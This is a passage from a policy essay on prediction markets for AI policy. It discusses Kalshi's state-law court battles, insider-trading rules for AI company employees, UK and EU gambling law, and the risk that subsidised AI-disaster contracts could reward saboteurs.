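Federal permission may not be enough, because many states regard event contracts as gambling. Kalshi argues that its contracts are swaps, a type of derivative, and that only the CFTC can regulate them. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed in April 2026 in a case against New Jersey, but three other appeals courts have since ruled against Kalshi. The Ninth Circuit sided with Nevada in August (ABC News, 2026, *Why is New Jersey taking the legal battle over prediction markets*). In September the Sixth Circuit held unanimously that sports contracts are not swaps, and that federal law would not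 protect them from state gambling law even if they were (Tupikova, 2026, *Sixth Circuit Rules 3-0 That Ohio and Tennessee Can Enforce Gambling Law*). In November the Fourth Circuit refused to stop Maryland from enforcing its gaming law against Kalshi, though two of the judges agreed for different reasons (Tupikova, 2026, *Fourth Circuit Refuses Kalshi Injunction Against Maryland*).

New Jersey has asked the Supreme Court to settle the matter. Ohio, 38 other states and the District of Columbia support the request, according to Tupikova (2026), in *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*. Utah has charged Kalshi and its two founders with felonies, a day after the CFTC sued to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws against the company. Vladeck (2026), in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, expects the Supreme Court to take up the question, perhaps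 in its current term.

These cases are mainly about sport, and courts could treat a contract on an AI bill differently. The Ninth Circuit sent the question of election contracts back to a lower court, as the law firm Proskauer explains in *Hedge or Bet*. But an exchange that loses its sports business in many states would have less money to run AI policy markets with little trading. States that forbid betting on elections might also object to betting on votes in Congress.

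### The people who know most

Employees of AI companies know about test results, release dates and security failures before anyone else. Hanson wants them to trade, but the law often forbids it.

US derivatives law allows more trading on private knowledge than the law on company shares does. A farmer can trade wheat futures knowing how their own harvest is going, because one purpose of the market is to help producers manage risk. But under a CFTC rule adopted in 2011, people may not trade on confidential information taken in breach of a duty, such as an employee's duty to an employer. Members of Congress and federal employees also may not trade on what they learn privately through their work. An engineer who had seen an alarming safety test, or a legislator's aide who knew that a bill was about to fail, would therefore risk prosecution if they made trades that corrected the price.

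AI companies have their own rules too. In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets.

Insiders make the price more accurate when they trade, but fear of them can also drive other traders away and leave too little trading for anyone to use the price. Suppose one trader in ten knows whether an event will happen, while everyone else thinks it is 50% likely and buys and sells at random. Someone who offers to trade with anyone will lose money to the insiders, and must sell at 55 cents and buy at 45 to break even. Under the version of Hanson's decision rule that requires a gap of twice the spread, the prices with and without a policy would then have to differ by 20 cents before the policy could pass, and few AI bills would have so large an effect.

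Enforcement will probably become easier, because a rule that moves event contracts to the futures reporting system from January 29, 2027 will require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). This conflicts with Hanson's hope that a junior employee could trade against the boss anonymously. The exchange could still hide the employee's name from the public and the employer, but an employee who was breaching a duty would have good reason not to trade.

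An AI company could avoid most of these problems by running a private market for its own staff, as Hewlett-Packard did, and allowing them to use what they know. The company could share the market's prices with a regulator, but it would control which questions employees could trade on.

### Public disgust and foreign law

Political opposition can end a market even if it is legal. The Pentagon's Policy Analysis Market would mostly have covered political, economic and military trends in eight Middle Eastern countries, but its website included sample contracts on the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack. Two senators denounced it on July 28, 2003, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day. A foundation that sponsored bets on deaths caused by AI could face the same reaction, however useful the prices were.

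Britain treats event contracts mainly as betting. The Gambling Commission licenses exchanges such as Betfair, and people can legally bet on politics. Insiders who bet can still commit a crime. In 2025 the commission charged 15 people with cheating over bets on the date of the 2024 general election. A British market on the date of an AI law would raise the same issue for ministers and their staff. Since 2019 the financial regulator has banned firms from selling ordinary consumers binary options, which pay a fixed sum or nothing.

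The European Union has no single system for these markets. Its members set their own gambling laws, and some have acted against foreign platforms. After France's gambling regulator investigated Polymarket in late 2024, the site stopped French users from trading. EU regulators also restricted the sale of binary options to consumers in 2018, and national authorities later introduced similar permanent bans. A forecasting contest with prizes would probably be easier to run than a market for an organiser who wanted informed participants from several European countries.

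### Lighter rules or firmer limits

Supporters of lighter rules think prices contain useful information and that bans would push traders to overseas sites with less supervision. PTG (2026), a trade group for firms that trade with their own money, told the CFTC that targeted rules serve the public better than broad bans. It wanted contracts that are hard to manipulate, objective data to settle them and fair access to relevant information. Those conditions would be hard for many AI contracts to meet, because a single company often holds the relevant data. Kalshi also argues that 50 state regulators cannot sensibly oversee one national exchange.

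Those who favour limits reply that most of this trading is gambling and produces little useful information. New Jersey's attorney general says the Supreme Court case will decide whether a multi-billion-dollar industry can ignore state laws on sports betting. The CFTC shares some of the concern about consumers. According to Gayed, on December 3 it proposed restrictions on advertising, "risk-free" bonuses, undisclosed payments to influencers and betting with credit cards. These restrictions would do little harm to a market meant for AI specialists.

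For contracts on AI disasters, the stronger reason for limits is that some traders might be able to cause the event. A subsidy makes this worse, because the sponsor pays whoever knows the answer, including someone who plans to cause the disaster. With b = $1,000 and a starting price of 1%, a saboteur could take at most about $4,600 from the sponsor, which is a small incentive for an attack. But this market would also pay an honest analyst only 22 cents for the discovery described earlier. In the $1.2 million markets on security breaches, a thief could make up to $1.9 million by buying contracts before the break-in.

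Contracts on whether a bill will pass are much less dangerous because nobody needs to commit violence or theft to win, though traders could still resort to bribery or lobbying. A reasonable policy would allow these contracts with strict rules for legislators and their staff, and keep large subsidies away from contracts on attacks and thefts. It would leave forecasting the most serious AI risks to people whose pay does not rise if the disaster happens.
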